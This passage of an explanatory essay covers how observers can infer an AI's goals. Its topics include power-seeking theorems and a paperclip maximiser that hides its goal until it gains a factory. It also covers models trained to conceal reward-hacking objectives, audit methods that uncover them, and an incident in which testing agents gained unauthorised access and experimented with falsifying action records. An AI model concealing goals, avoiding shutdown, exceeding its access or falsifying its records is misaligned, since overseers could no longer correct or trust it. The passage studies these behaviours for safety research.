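But telling the models the probability also changed the preferences that their decisions implied. They acted as if the disadvantage of passing the case to somebody else had grown relative to that of making a wrong diagnosis. When the researchers predicted how much each model's decisions would improve by assuming that only its beliefs had changed, the predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements. Allowing the preferences to change as well raised the correlation to 0.75.

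Varying how much an agent knows can also help. *Bayesian Identification* (Lu, 2019) shows that choices under two levels of information, one strictly more informative than the other, can identify both beliefs and state-dependent utilities. If the observer already knows how informative the agent's signals are, one level is enough.

The shipments show roughly how this works. The clip counter and the clip-year counter trade alike when neither knows the destination. Suppose each then learns it before every trade. A machine that correctly expected the dry warehouse 80 per cent of the time will ask for dry clips in 80 per cent of trades, and one that correctly expected it half the time will ask for them in half. The method depends on the machine's expectation having been correct. If the clip counter expected the dry warehouse 80 per cent of the time but the true figure was half, it would also ask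 for dry clips in half of the trades, and would look like the clip-year counter.

Tsakas adds a second uncertain event, or proxy, to the original one. Suppose the sick man enters a trial in which he has an equal chance of getting a new drug or a placebo. His wife knows this but not which he receives. The observer offers her bets on whether he got the placebo, some that count only if he recovers and others that count only if he doesn't. If she thinks the drug would raise his chance of recovery from 10 to 30 per cent, the calculation runs as follows:

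1. Her bets imply a 25 per cent chance that he got the placebo if he recovers, and a 56.25 per cent chance if he doesn't.
2. These must average out to the 50 per cent she knows about. That happens only if she puts his overall chance of recovery at 20 per cent, since 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.5625 = 0.5.
3. Her chance of recovery with the placebo is therefore 0.2 × 0.25 / 0.5, or 10 per cent, which is her original belief.

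He has recovered whichever way such a bet turns out, so it no longer matters how much money means to her if he recovers. But the method assumes that once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which treatment he received. Side effects from the drug would break that assumption, and an observer could not tell this from her bets alone. Tsakas argues that an observer who chooses the proxy to suit the problem can usually make the assumption plausible. According to *Belief identification by proxy* (2023), none of the proposed solutions has become standard, largely because most need complex and cumbersome data.

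Another approach is to let the agent influence which state occurs. For example, only the clip-year counter would pay to steer the shipment. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) disputes the common view that this is the only solution. One weakness of the approach is that a machine might pay just to keep a damp warehouse out of use, whatever clips were worth there, so the observer would have to check whether the payment grew with the number of clips in the shipment.

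An observer who knows an agent's goal can learn a great deal about its beliefs through experiments. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt showing that if an agent always chooses the best action as an experimenter alters its environment, its choices identify its causal model of everything that affects its utility.

An experimenter could offer the medical AI a third treatment that cures a known share of patients on the second drug, and raise that share until the AI prefers the third treatment to treatment 1. An AI with model A would switch at 80 per cent, and one with model B at 40 per cent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends a related result, in which researchers estimate an agent's world model by giving the agent many different goals. The estimates are less accurate if the agent acts partly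 at random.

These methods work only if the agent is competent. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent doesn't perform reliably across the goals, one can construct a false world model under which the same behaviour looks competent. The observer must also know the agent's goal or be able to set it, so the methods don't help an observer who wants to learn the agent's beliefs in order to find its goal.

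### Assuming that values stay the same

Observers can avoid the problem by assuming, as Savage did, that an outcome is worth the same in every state. *The shape of incomplete preferences* calls this assumption arbitrary and untestable. The assumption holds by definition for a machine known to count clips, but an observer who makes it while trying to find out whether a machine counts clips or clip-years would be assuming the answer.

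For people, the assumption is least safe where health is at stake. The economist Mononen warns in a working paper that it can lead to wrong conclusions about beliefs and wrong predictions of choices, and gives health insurance as a standard example. Someone who declines insurance may think illness unlikely, or may expect to have little use for money when ill. An insurer that assumed the first reason might publish figures on how common illness is, but these would not change the mind of a customer who already believed them and declined for the second reason.

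## A paperclip maximiser that conceals its goal

Observers could not tell what the medical AI would do, even though it concealed nothing. A paperclip maximiser can be hard to identify for two other reasons. Early on, it may do exactly what a machine with a different goal would do. It may also benefit from being mistaken for another kind of machine, and so imitate that kind on purpose.

### Steel first, then clips or staples

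An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. Omohundro argued in 2008 that capable systems with very different final goals would share many instrumental ones, and Bostrom later called this instrumental convergence. Bostrom's list of shared goals includes staying in existence, keeping the same final goal, thinking better, inventing better technology and acquiring resources. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

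Suppose two machines each have a small coil of wire. One values every clip at 1 and nothing else, and the other does the same for staples. Both face this decision tree:

- Use the wire now: 10 clips or 10 staples.
- Trade the wire for a supply of steel, and then:
  - leave the steel in the open. There is an even chance that thieves take it all, and otherwise it makes 1,000 clips or 1,000 staples.
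  - spend a tenth of the steel on a fence that keeps thieves out, and then:
    - set the press for clips: 900 clips.
    - set the press for staples: 900 staples.

Each machine compares 10 of the objects it maximises with an expected 500 and a certain 900. Both get the steel and build the fence, and they differ only when they set the press. An observer who starts out thinking the two goals equally likely still thinks so after the first two choices, and is certain of the goal after the third. Even if getting the steel took ten years, the observer would learn nothing about the goal until after the fence was built.

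The machines act alike because for every way of making clips in this tree, there is a way of making just as many staples. If staples needed thinner wire, and the machines had to choose the thickness when they ordered the steel, an observer could tell them apart by their first order. Both goals are also large, whereas a machine that wanted just ten clips by this evening would use the coil at once. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a machine whose only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible, and hoarding resources would only delay it.

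### What the theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised instrumental convergence mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and ask what the best policy would be under most reward functions, meaning most ways of rearranging the same rewards among the states.

Suppose an agent can end up switched off, in room 1 or in room 2, and will stay there for good. These endings have rewards of 3, 1 and 0, in some order. Being switched off has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders. In the other four, the best policy avoids it. With 1,000 possible endings and 1,000 different rewards, being switched off would be best in one arrangement in 1,000. Turner and his co-authors make a similar point about Pac-Man, where dying at once leads to one ending and staying alive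 keeps thousands available.

The general result compares two actions, where the options that follow one include a copy of the options that follow the other. Under certain conditions on how the states connect, the action with more options is optimal for at least as many arrangements of any set of rewards across the states. The proof works by swapping the rewards between the smaller set of options and its copy in the larger one. This turns each arrangement that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger, so at least as many arrangements favour the larger set.

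"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as roughly the average reward per step the agent could get from then on, taken over many reward functions. If each reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, because that is the average of the higher of two such rewards.

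The theorems apply to perfect policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't choose rewards at random, and they only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), later work extended the results to some imperfect policies and to agents that learn goals of their own.

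Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the counting depends on how one divides up the states. Suppose developers replace the single state of being switched off with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so developers would have an easy remedy. If instead a sensible agent would see that one way of counting sheep is much like another, then we can infer little from the number of states about whether it would avoid being switched off either. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on its own values, and most rearrangements of those values are irrelevant to what it will do.

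Thorstad and Gallow both object to inferring that an agent will pursue something because it would be useful. Gallow says that a billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to seek it because he values his time more. When he assumes that a machine's desires are random, he finds that it will tend to leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep more choices for later, but he finds no general tendency to seek survival or resources. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that the thesis also needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. This is simple for the two machines in the tree, since each wants the highest expected number of its own objects.

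*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses decision trees to defend part of the thesis. Suppose one option gives an agent every gamble that another option offers, and also lets it shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. Every expected utility maximiser will then choose the first option, unless it is indifferent between all outcomes. With some idealisation, this covers survival, because an agent that survives could usually do nothing and get whatever would have followed its destruction. It also covers general-purpose resources such as money and energy. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such options without information about the agent's final goal.

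That limit makes it harder to predict what an agent will do, but easier for an observer to identify its goal. An agent's choice is evidence of its goal when different goals rank the options differently, but not when one option is better for every goal. The observer's difficulty arises whenever the particular goals under consideration recommend the same steps. It does not depend on a claim about most possible goals, and Thorstad's objections do not affect it. Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts most about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. The early steps of those agents would also reveal the least about their goals.

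### When copying pays

The clip and staple machines had nothing to gain from what anyone believed about them. Suppose a factory owner wants a machine that fills customers' orders, and gives a new machine a 100-day trial. Each day customers order 600 clips and 400 staples. A machine whose goal is to fill orders makes exactly that. A paperclip maximiser could make more clips during the trial by producing 1,000 a day, but if the owner believes its goal is to fill orders, it will get a larger factory at the end of the trial and make a million more clips.

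Copying the order-filler costs the maximiser 400 clips a day, or 40,000 over the trial. The maximiser will copy if

cost per day × number of days < increase in its chance of getting the factory × value of the factory.

With these numbers, it will copy if doing so raises its chance of getting the factory by more than 4 percentage points. Once it has the factory, it has no further reason to make staples. Writers on AI safety call such a change of behaviour a treacherous turn.

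Economists treat situations like this as signalling problems, in which one side knows its own type and the other must infer it from what the first side does. If both types behave alike, which economists call pooling, the owner learns nothing. The types behave differently, and the owner can tell them apart, when a maximiser would lose more than it could gain by imitating an order-filler. A real order-filler loses nothing by acting like one, so the owner can make the trial more demanding without excluding the machine he wants.

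He could make the trial longer, for example. After 2,500 days, the maximiser would have given up a million clips, and the factory would not be worth more than that even if the machine were certain to get it. He could also raise the number of clips it gives up each day, or offer it a single large chance to make clips. If the machine controls enough steel for two million clips and still uses it to fill orders for staples, it has given up more than the factory was worth.

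Such tests have limits. The owner has to risk real steel to offer a real temptation, and a maximiser that doubts the offer is real expects to lose little by declining it. The temptation must also be larger than what the machine expects to gain later. If it expects to turn the whole Earth into paperclips, the owner has nothing comparable to offer.

Whether the machine conceals its goal also depends on how heavily it discounts future clips. Suppose it discounts them by 5 per cent a day. By making staples during the 100 days, it then gives up about 8,000 clips in present value, while a million clips at the end are worth only about 5,900. It therefore makes clips from the first morning, and the owner identifies it at once. Waiting is worthwhile only for maximisers that discount future clips little or not at all, including the version whose utility is the total number of clips.

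### What a clean record shows

Suppose the owner begins with a 10 per cent probability that the machine is a maximiser copying an order-filler, and a 90 per cent probability that it is a real order-filler. Call a day clean if the machine makes exactly what customers ordered. If *p* is the starting probability of a copier and *q* is the chance that a copier has a clean day, then after *n* clean days

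probability of a copier = *pqⁿ* / (*pqⁿ* + 1 − *p*),

provided that a real order-filler never makes a mistake and a copier's slips are independent of one another.

If the copy is perfect, *q* is 1 and the probability of a copier stays at 10 per cent however long the trial lasts. If the copier slips on 1 per cent of days, its chance of 100 days without a slip is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The probability of a copier then falls to 0.037 / (0.037 + 0.9), or about 4 per cent.

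| Clean days | Copier never slips | Copier slips on 0.1% of days | Copier slips on 1% of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 3.9% | less than 0.001% |

The owner is unlikely to know which column applies. Suppose he thinks half of all copiers never slip and the other half slip on 1 per cent of days. After 100 clean days, the probability that he has a copier is about 7 per cent. More clean days will gradually rule out the copiers that sometimes slip, but not those that never do, so the probability will never fall below about 5.3 per cent. That limit depends on how common he thought perfect copiers were at the start, and more clean days can't correct a mistake in that estimate.

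Clean days and wrong orders are both weaker evidence if a real order-filler also makes honest mistakes. If it gets an order wrong on 0.5 per cent of days, 100 clean days lower the probability of a copier only from 10 to about 6 per cent. A wrong order on the first day would be conclusive if a real order-filler never made mistakes, but here it raises the probability only from 10 to about 18 per cent.

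The kind of trial matters more than the number of trials. A day spent buying steel and building fences is clean for both machines even if neither is pretending, so it should not count towards *n*. The calculation also assumes that a copier is equally likely to slip every day. If it would slip only in circumstances that the trial never includes, *q* is 1 for every day the owner sees. Researchers need a system whose concealed goal they already know to measure a slip rate instead of guessing it.

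### An agent that wants others to read its goal

So far the maximiser has gained by hiding its goal, but Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* that an agent may do better by letting others see its goal and changing it to one they like. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.

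In one thought experiment, a paperclip maximiser has reached roughly human intelligence, and its programmers are afraid of it and may switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they know it would break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want.

As in Bostrom's argument, the machine judges the change by its present goal, but here that goal favours the change. Suppose the machine would make a million clips if left alone with its old goal, and half as many after the change:

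| What the machine does | Clips it expects |
|---|---|
| Keeps its goal openly, and the programmers switch it off | 0 |
| Really changes its goal | 500,000 |
| Pretends to change its goal | 1,000,000 × the chance that nobody finds out |

Pretending is better only if the machine is more likely than not to succeed. In the story, it considers pretending but decides that the programmers are too likely to catch it.

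The machine may have reason to change its utility function as well as its behaviour, because the programmers respond to both the behaviour and the function itself, or what they can see of it. If they responded only to behaviour, the machine could keep its old function and still act as the new one would require whenever that led to more clips. Miller and colleagues therefore give three conditions that most such cases meet: the agent expects the change to be better by its old utility function, it cares how others will treat it, and those others can at least partly observe the function. Omohundro had already allowed for an exception of this kind, in which an agent adds a taste for revenge and shows it to an opponent to deter an attack.

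They present this as a challenge to the strong orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal in any environment. A more intelligent machine would better understand how others respond to its goal, so its goal would come to depend on its intelligence. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* questions goal preservation more directly, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. If so, an observer has even less reason to assume that the agent still has the goal behind last year's behaviour.

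The ability to reveal a goal can also put pressure on agents that would prefer to hide it. If everybody knows that a machine could make itself verifiably honest, its failure to do so counts against it. Miller and his co-authors compare this to a spell that compels a person to tell the truth. Anyone who declined to cast it on themselves before a business negotiation would look less trustworthy than if no such spell existed.

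Honesty doesn't always benefit the machine, however. In another of their examples, a machine defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one and raids the surrounding fields if unsure. A machine that cannot lie will announce that a strong castle is strong, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak, and destroys it. If everyone knows that the machine can lie, its announcements carry no information and the attacker always raids. Suppose the machine loses 100 if the castle is destroyed and 20 if the fields are raided. It then loses 50 on average if it cannot lie, but only 20 if it can. If a raid meant a loss of 60, the machine would be better off unable to lie.

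Miller and his co-authors also think that a machine which tries to hide its utility function will almost certainly reveal parts of it, at least to observers of similar intelligence. They argue that hiding it would mean acting against the machine's own interests, and that people often give away their values despite trying to hide them. This is plausible for a machine that conceals its goal only when doing so barely hinders that goal, but less convincing for one that conceals it however great the hindrance, as the perfect copier does. They acknowledge that a machine would serve its old goal better by faking a change of utility function than by making one, so other agents would look for evidence that is hard to fake. Those agents would also have to consider whether the change was permanent.

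The argument is most useful to observers while the machine still needs them. Miller and his co-authors say that a machine far more powerful than everyone else would probably not change its utility function, because it would not care how others treated it. They also say that their analysis does not weaken the case for worrying about AGI.

Even if observers can read a machine's current goal, it may differ from the goal the machine had before anyone was watching. In an extreme case, many machines of similar ability compete so fiercely that any slight disadvantage is fatal. Each might then give up nearly all of its original goal for one that makes others treat it well, and the survivors could end up with almost the same utility function. This is only a possibility, but if it happened, an observer could read a survivor's goal correctly and still be unable to tell whether it was originally meant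 to make paperclips or staples.

### Concealment that never ends

Suppose the maximiser fills orders for ever, giving up 400 clips every day and never getting anything in return. In terms of behaviour, it then has a different goal from an order-filler only if it would act differently in some situation that never arises.

The maximiser might switch to making clips if its owner lost all power to stop it. If so, the two machines have different policies, and their behaviour could show the difference, but it never will because the owner never loses that power. Their records are identical only because nobody has put them in the situation where they differ, as with the cautious factory machine and the one that counts clips one for one.

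If the machine would fill orders in every possible situation, it has the same policy as an order-filler, and it is hard to see why anyone should call it a paperclip maximiser. A maximiser imitates an order-filler because it expects to make more paperclips later. This machine would keep filling orders even when it knew that doing so could not lead to more paperclips later, and so even when it expected another action to produce more.

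A machine could avoid this contradiction if it always believed that the reward would come tomorrow. It would want clips but make staples every day because of this false belief. If any evidence could correct the belief, an experimenter could supply it and watch the machine change its behaviour. If no evidence could, the machine's policy would again be the same as the order-filler's. Armstrong and Mindermann's result would then apply, since the policy fits both a planner that wants clips and has a fixed delusion and a planner that wants to fill orders and has no delusion.

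Economists who define preference by choice would say that these two machines have the same preferences. Philosophers who think a preference explains a choice can say that they differ, because the first machine calculates a number of clips every morning and acts on it. An engineer with access to both programs could find that calculation. If she deleted the first machine's false belief, it would stop making staples. The second machine has no such belief.

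## A language model trained to hide an objective

A team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, trained a version of Claude to pursue an objective and hide it, then asked other researchers to find out what the objective was. This let the team study concealment in a system whose goal it already knew. Samuel Marks and his colleagues published the experiment in March 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

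### The planted objective

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second neural network that scores replies in place of a person. If the reward model has biases that people don't share, the language model can raise its score by exploiting them. The planted objective was to score highly with reward models, whether or not people liked the result. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the team invented 52 biases. One was a preference for chocolate in recipes, whatever the dish, and another was for a style of naming variables that Python programmers don't normally use.

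Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe how the original team trained the model:

1. They trained it on invented documents about the 52 biases.
2. They trained it to imitate replies written under special instructions.
3. They used reinforcement learning to reward it for exploiting the biases and for hiding its objective.

One of the invented biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to any reply admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour. A model with the objective of getting high scores would therefore deny that such flaws might affect it, much as a paperclip maximiser might make staples during its trial. But the team also rewarded concealment directly, so the denials could be just a trained habit.

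The objective itself is open to the same doubt, because the chocolate and the variable names could come from a single goal or from dozens of separate habits. The replication, which used a Llama model, tested this by holding back five of the biases. The documents described them, but the next stage of training included no examples where they applied. That stage still made the model exploit the five more often. Separate habits, one for each rewarded bias, would not explain this, but either a goal of scoring highly or a general habit of doing whatever reward models rate highly, according to the documents, would.

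### What four teams found

Marks and his colleagues gave the original model to four teams who didn't know its objective. Three teams could examine the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a sample of the training data. All three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and VentureBeat reports that the team failed despite extensive efforts.

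That team could still have asked for a recipe and noticed the chocolate. It would then have had to work out what connects chocolate in recipes with odd variable names in code, and many explanations fit so few examples. The training documents describe the connection, so a team that could search them had a much easier task.

Researchers also looked for evidence inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. Some features were active when the model was exploiting its objective, even in response to innocent questions.

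Another technique needed only the model's outputs. The model had been trained to conceal its objective when writing as an assistant, but it sometimes revealed the objective when researchers made it write the user's next message instead. Sheshadri and colleagues report that this happened in 1.2 per cent of samples from the original model. The rate was 11.4 per cent when researchers had the same model complete a passage about the assistant in the third person. At 1.2 per cent, an investigator who took 100 independent samples would have about a 70 per cent chance of seeing at least one revealing message.

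These rates depend on how the developers trained the model to conceal its objective. The replication added a training round in which another AI system wrote questions to draw out the objective, and the model learned to favour answers that hid it. After that round, both techniques revealed almost nothing. One internal feature was still active when the model exploited its biases, whether it was quoting a country's population or recommending a film. It was also active on the training documents, and on chemistry and other technical subjects. The researchers did not test whether an investigator who had never seen the documents would have understood the feature.

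The original game cannot show whether the weights or the training data mattered more, because every successful team had both. Anthropic later built an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internals. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to fix on its first idea, but pooling the findings of many agents raised the figure to 42 per cent. Searching the data and examining the internals were both key to success. However, Anthropic had developed the agent on this same game, so its results elsewhere could be worse.

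In one run, the agent guessed from the model's internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to it. Training data may be less useful outside the laboratory, because a goal that arose by accident would not come with a set of documents describing it.

### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

Testing these methods on a single model cannot establish how well they work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, for example, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Each behaviour has four versions because the team combined two methods of instilling it (training on example conversations or on documents describing it) with two methods of discouraging confession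 (training the model to imitate replies that reveal nothing, with or without also penalising replies that confess).

Not every behaviour on this list implies a goal. A model that secretly tries to make users emotionally attached to it has something like a goal, but one that becomes more cheerful as a conversation continues may have only a habit, like the robot that shoots blue objects.

A Claude model served as the investigator. It questioned each model at length, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A language model judged whether any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and every set of tools.

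| What the investigator could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many messages that the model wrote as the user | 53.2% |
| Many replies whose opening words were chosen for the model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from another automated tester | 30.9% |
| Replies produced while pushing the model's internals towards honesty | 22.3% |

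The three most successful tools used only the model's outputs, and a helper model supplied varied prompts. Without the helper, the tools did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator often didn't use them.

The gain may not show that outputs are enough, because most of it came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents. Prompting models to continue plain text led the investigator to the behaviour in 86.6 per cent of runs on the document-trained models with the milder training against confession. These models had learned by predicting documents, so asking them to continue one probably brought out what they had read. In that case, the investigator was learning about the training data through the outputs.

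The hardest models to investigate were those the team had trained on example conversations and penalised for confessing. The average success rate for these was 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that examined or altered a model's internals raised success with the easiest group from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but slightly lowered it for models penalised for confessing.

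Sometimes the investigator had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that simply returned the answers the tests expected. A tool found internal features for the format of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and never discovered the cheating.

Later work found that getting a model to report on itself can be effective. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) adds a small trained component that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. The method outperformed every earlier one on AuditBench. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases about race, gender and age in models that answered clinical questions. An investigator using only the models' outputs did best on race and worst on age. Its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model mentioned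 the bias in its written reasoning, so an investigator may do well mainly with models that state what they are doing.

A low success rate can also mean that there was little to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. Only seven showed their supposed behaviour both on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and much more often than an ordinary model did. The paper's method, which retrains a limited part of the model, worked on all seven.

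Most of these figures don't measure false alarms, since an AuditBench investigator could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models in its test. A person working with an automated investigator identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and accused neither harmless one. But nobody had trained those saboteurs to conceal what they were doing.

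### The stick insect, the dog and the poker player

All these experiments need somebody to decide which models count as deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argue that this is harder than it looks. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. Calling a reply deceptive in this sense means making a claim about what the model believes and wants, which is what the experiment was meant to find out.

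They adapt a scale of deception that Mitchell and Thompson devised for animals in 1986. A stick insect misleads predators through the shape of its body and cannot stop doing so. A dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may have learned that whining gets the door opened, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks, and would play differently against an opponent who could not be fooled.

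One can test the dog by having its owner look clearly sceptical. If the dog still whines in the same way, the whining is more likely to be a learned response. If it changes its approach according to what the owner seems to believe, it is more like the poker player.

A language model's behaviour can be equally ambiguous. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model summarised loan applications, and its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, so the model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may have learned to write harsher summaries for some nationalities without representing the monitor at all. Smith and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely because the task was so narrow, but say only further investigation could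 settle the question.

Even when researchers plant the deception deliberately, somebody still has to check whether the model acquired the intended belief or goal, because ordinary training shapes what a model does. Before its training in concealment, the replicated model openly attributed its odd replies to the biases of reward models, which the researchers take as proof that it knew its objective. But its explanation also cited an Oxford study that exists only in the training documents. The model had clearly learned the documents' contents and could apply them to its own replies, but this does not show that a wish for high scores caused those replies. After the training in concealment, the model no longer provided even this evidence.

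### Playing a part, or believing it

Researchers often get a model to deceive by placing it in a story. In an example from MASK, a test of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who must tell the US president whether a store of documents is secure. The prompt mentions a breach that nobody else knows about. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was well, which would count as dishonest under MASK. But Gemini also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as a novelist might, so it may have been writing a character who lies rather than trying to deceive its reader.

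Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect such prompts in real use. Newer and larger models mostly described them as unconvincing. When asked who had probably written them, Gemini often said it was an AI safety researcher. It almost always identified itself correctly when asked to stop role-playing. These answers don't prove that Gemini regarded the scene as fiction while answering, because the questions could have raised that suspicion.

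Prompts can also change what a model believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different language model, it kept saying so and was very hard to persuade otherwise. If it really believed this, its answer was false but honest. Gemini may instead have been obeying the prompt, but the researchers doubt this because it gave up the identity more easily when told to "pretend" to be Qwen or to be some implausible character. This evidence is only suggestive, since a model might obey "you are" more strictly than "pretend you are".

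Biologists have an advantage here, even though they cannot question their subjects. They usually know roughly what an animal wants, while nobody knows which drives, if any, to assume for a language model. An animal's beliefs are also fairly stable, whereas a new prompt intended to reveal a model's belief may change it.

In conversation, a model's words are its only actions. Someone who says a safe is empty and then sneaks back to open it shows that he doesn't believe what he said, but a model that makes two contradictory statements doesn't show which one it believes. Smith and colleagues therefore see some promise in studying models that use tools or write software, where what a model does can contradict what it says.

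### Changing one fact at a time

These ambiguities are not hopeless, because experimenters can run the same model again and again with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a dog. Smith and colleagues themselves recommend such counterfactual tests for separating learned responses from strategic ones. Suppose a model adds chocolate to every recipe, and an experimenter wants to choose between three explanations:

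| What the prompt adds | It wants a high score | It adds chocolate from habit | It adds chocolate unless told that somebody dislikes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Chocolate | Chocolate | Chocolate |
| The reward model dislikes chocolate | No chocolate | Chocolate | No chocolate |
| The user dislikes chocolate, but the reward model likes it | Chocolate | Chocolate | No chocolate |

All the explanations predict the original behaviour, but each predicts a different pattern across the three prompts. The test works only if the model believes the prompt. If the model still added chocolate after being told that the reward model scores it lower, the experimenter could ask it to predict the scores of two recipes. Correct predictions would suggest that the model believed the prompt and was adding chocolate anyway.

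Such tests rule out some explanations but leave more than one. A person who has forgotten a keycard may say it is at home. There may be no fact about whether they believe it is on the bed or in a coat pocket, and for many purposes the difference doesn't matter.

### Two motives for one act

Written reasoning can help when nobody has run such a test in advance. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and if that text states an intention to deceive, the case is usually easy to label. The method misses any deception that a model doesn't write down, and Smith and colleagues warn that more capable models may learn not to write it down.

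Investigators relied on this kind of evidence after an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised access to the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The agents might have been looking for the answers to the test or for information about how the automated scorer worked. Either motive would have led them to the same systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, concluded that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to understand the scorer.

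The investigators had more than a thousand records of the agents' actions and reasoning. Greenblatt reports that the agents' most common reason for joining in was to learn how the scorer worked, although some were looking for solutions to their tasks. The circumstances support this account. Many agents were already confident that their task was impossible, and the group had found a way to generate the codes that counted as answers. The agents mistakenly thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained a code, so they believed a stolen answer would not be enough.

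The agents' reasoning might have been misleading, since some agents experimented with falsifying the records of their actions. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents showed little interest in altering the record of their reasoning, and that the falsification they discussed was aimed at the automated scorer, not at people. Their reasoning is therefore better evidence of motive than a statement prepared for an investigator.

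## An agent trained to reach a coin and the problem of specifying goals

Engineers who build a system have an advantage over an outside observer because they decide what to reward. But the system can earn full reward in training and still pursue a different goal when its surroundings change. The standard demonstration uses a simple video game.

### Running past the coin

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, which ended the level, and no reward for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

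The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this "goal misgeneralisation", which means that an agent in a new environment keeps its abilities but pursues a goal other than the one its trainers rewarded.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes this from goal misspecification, or outer alignment failure, in which people give a system a badly chosen goal. For example, human feedback in one experiment made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. The reward in CoinRun did not have this fault, because the agent received it only for reaching the coin.

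An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it fairly often by accident, so its success rate should be compared with a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later repetition of the experiment in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

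When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it in the test levels, and more randomisation helped further. An agent that kept running to the end and missed the coin in half of the altered levels would have lost only 1 per cent of its total reward, so a small loss can be enough to change what an agent learns. Rohin Shah and his colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level could find coins anywhere.

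"Run to the end" was only a guess at what the original agent had learned, because it might have been running to the wall. Langosco's team tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going through it every time, which suggests that it had learned to move right.

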